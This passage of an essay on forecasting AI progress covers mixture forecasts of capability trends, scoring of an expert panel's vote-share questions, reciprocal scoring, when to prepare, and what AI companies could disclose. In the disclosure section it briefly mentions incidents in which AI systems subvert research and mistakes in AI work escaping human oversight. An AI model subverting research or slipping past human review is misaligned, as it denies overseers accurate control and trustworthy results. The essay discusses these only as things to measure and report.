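| Probability of the faster pace | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 240 | 490 |
| 40% | 140 | 410 | 3,900 |
| 50% | 150 | 810 | 4,300 |
| 60% | 170 | 1,600 | 4,600 |
| 100% | 1,400 | 2,700 | 5,400 |

If the two paces are weighted equally, the 90th percentile is about 28 times the 10th, compared with four times for either pace alone. The forecast is also skewed because growth compounds. The 90th percentile is about 3,500 hours above the median and the 10th is only about 660 below it, so the average is 1,700 hours, twice the median.

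Someone might instead assume a pace halfway between the two, about 5.5 times a year, which also leads to 810 hours. With the same factor-of-two range, she would claim an 80% chance of a result between 405 and 1,620 hours. The mixed forecast gives that range only a 17% chance, because most of it lies between the results that the two trends predict. Todd made a similar mistake when he chose numbers halfway between an old trend and a newer, faster one. The halfway pace can also mislead someone planning for a date. It puts a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, in mid-2029, while the faster pace would reach it about eight months earlier and the slower pace not until late 2030.

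The median of such a forecast can change a lot when the forecaster's view changes only slightly. Raising the probability of the faster pace from 40% to 60% almost quadruples the median but hardly changes the ends of the range. The forecaster should therefore publish the whole range and the probability she gives each pace.

METR's latest doubling time favours the faster pace for now, since the predicted slowdown hasn't appeared. Its weight should probably be lower for other kinds of work, because Epoch AI found an acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. A mixture also covers only the trends its author thought of. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from fully taking over its own development, so a forecaster might add a third, even faster trend with a small weight.

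### Questions that a panel will settle

No published number will settle some forecasts, such as whether AI progress up to 2030 was "rapid". For this question, the expert panel LEAP gives its members descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress. Members estimate what percentage of the panel will choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the closest match to reality. The institute that runs the panel can then count the votes and score the forecasts.

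The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and many people have repeated that. Critics pointed out in November 2025 that the 23% was a forecast of a vote share. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote doesn't necessarily give that candidate a 55% chance of winning.

Experts can predict the same vote share even if they disagree about how likely rapid progress is. In an invented example, Maria gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 75% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if progress turns out to be rapid, and 10% otherwise. Her expected vote share is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 10%, or 23%. Paul gives rapid progress only a 5% chance but thinks the panel is easily impressed, so he expects 80% if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. His expected share is also 23%. The institute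 scores squared errors, so 23% is the best answer for both of them. If it scored absolute errors, Maria's best answer would be 10%, the share she considers most likely.

The institute corrected its report and summary to say that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the format by saying that a plain opinion about progress can never be scored, and that its main findings rested on several other pieces of evidence. The correction doesn't fully fix the result, since at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and others probably gave ordinary probabilities too. The 23% is best read as a sign that most experts doubted the rapid scenario without ruling it out. Asking for a direct probability as well would have avoided the problem.

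*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects to the choice of scenarios and stresses how much the framing of a question can matter. In an earlier survey by the same institute, a change in wording altered people's estimates of the risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. Even LEAP's slow scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and a reader who sees this labelled "slow" may think faster progress is likely.

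### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters without waiting for a later vote. In the method described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two separate groups, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, each person's best strategy is to give an honest best guess. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the truth a Schelling point, meaning an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

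In a randomised experiment, forecasters who worked this way were as accurate as a group scored against real outcomes, and both groups did better than a third with neither incentive. A second study used the method to rank 13 American policies by their effect on deaths from COVID-19. The randomised experiment had to use questions with known answers, so it doesn't prove that the method works for events decades away.

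The method can fail if everyone expects everyone else to be lazy, since three forecasters who all write down zero would agree perfectly and win the prize. Karger and colleagues show that forecasters won't settle on this shortcut if they know that at least one member will always do the work, even if they don't know which one. Private information is a harder problem, because a forecaster who has read something the other group hasn't seen gains by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%.

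That remedy works for obscure articles but not for trade secrets. An AI company's employees can't share unreleased results with a forecasting team, and an auditor who has read redacted evidence would earn more by forecasting as if they hadn't read it. The method also can't correct an error that both groups share, and the forecasters of 2022 mostly erred in the same direction about AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend it in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a supplement to ordinary scoring, which seems the right role here.

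### When to prepare

People often have to act before they know which forecast is right. Suppose that preparing for fast progress takes 1 unit of resources, and that people who are unprepared when it comes lose 10 units. If p is the probability of fast progress, people who do nothing lose 10p units on average. This is more than the 1 unit needed to prepare when p is above 10%, so preparing is worthwhile above that threshold. More generally, the threshold is the resources needed to prepare divided by the loss that preparing prevents.

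This rule often makes precision unnecessary. Someone who can't decide whether the faster pace has a 40% or a 60% chance should prepare either way, even though the two medians differ by a factor of four. But a person whose range is 5% to 20% needs a more careful estimate.

The threshold rises if preparation works badly or does harm:

| Effect of preparing | Prepare above |
|---|---|
| Prevents the whole loss of 10 | 10% |
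| Prevents half of the loss | 20% |
| Prevents the whole loss, but does harm worth 3 if progress turns out slow | 31% |
| Prevents the whole loss, but does harm worth 3 in either case | 40% |

A student who gives up a medical degree because AI might replace doctors loses a career if it doesn't. Governments can make the same kind of mistake. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that rapid progress could push officials into hasty measures, such as restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. The simple rule fails completely when preparing for an outcome changes its probability. A country that rushes to build advanced AI so that others won't surprise it may bring about the fast progress it feared, so it has to compare the full consequences of each policy.

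The decision also depends on timing. Suppose p is 15% and preparing costs 1. If a result due in six months will reveal the pace, and preparation will still work then, waiting reduces the expected cost to 0.15, because there is an 85% chance that no preparation will be needed. Cheap steps that are easy to reverse make sense at low probabilities, while expensive or permanent ones can wait for better evidence, unless the delay would make them useless.

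### What companies could disclose

Better public data would narrow the range of reasonable probabilities. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. Some are easy for a company to calculate, such as the share of its research spending that goes to computing or how it divides computing between activities. Others take more work to track, such as how researchers spend their time or how often mistakes in AI-generated work escape human review. One measure, the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a given score, tracks the pace of progress directly.

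Companies have begun to publish figures of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. OpenAI reports the use and cost of agents, the number of experiments, code changes, and its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam wants companies to compete to be the most open, and calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

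Standard measures would let outsiders compare companies and notice changes sooner, but most are ambiguous on their own. A falling number of researchers may be a sign of automation, but a company that is automating quickly can also hire quickly. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's heaviest users run up coding-agent bills of up to $23,000 a day, which shows heavy use but not the value of the work. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures might suggest. As long as publication is voluntary, companies can also choose flattering definitions or drop a measure that starts to look bad. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several measures together.

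Auditors can use evidence that is too sensitive to publish. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, to check safety practices, report incidents and monitor its measures. Several auditors would be harder to influence than one, and they could disagree in public. But their value depends on what they are allowed to publish. If Anthropic can redact their evidence as it redacted METR's, readers will get more verdicts but won't be much better able to check them.

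Governments could compel disclosure, even from companies that refuse audits. Some American states have begun to legislate for frontier developers, and METR cites New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments on subjects such as their use of computing and incidents in which AI systems subvert research, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. A common legal definition would make the figures comparable, and a company couldn't stop reporting when its numbers became awkward.

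The main objection is that the information could leak and help rivals speed up, which is also the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. Industry totals offer limited protection when only a few companies matter. If two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. Fixed definitions may also become outdated within a year or two, as many benchmarks have, and companies may reclassify their spending to fit the definitions. Confidential reports would help officials decide when to act, but the public would have to take the officials' word as well as the companies'.
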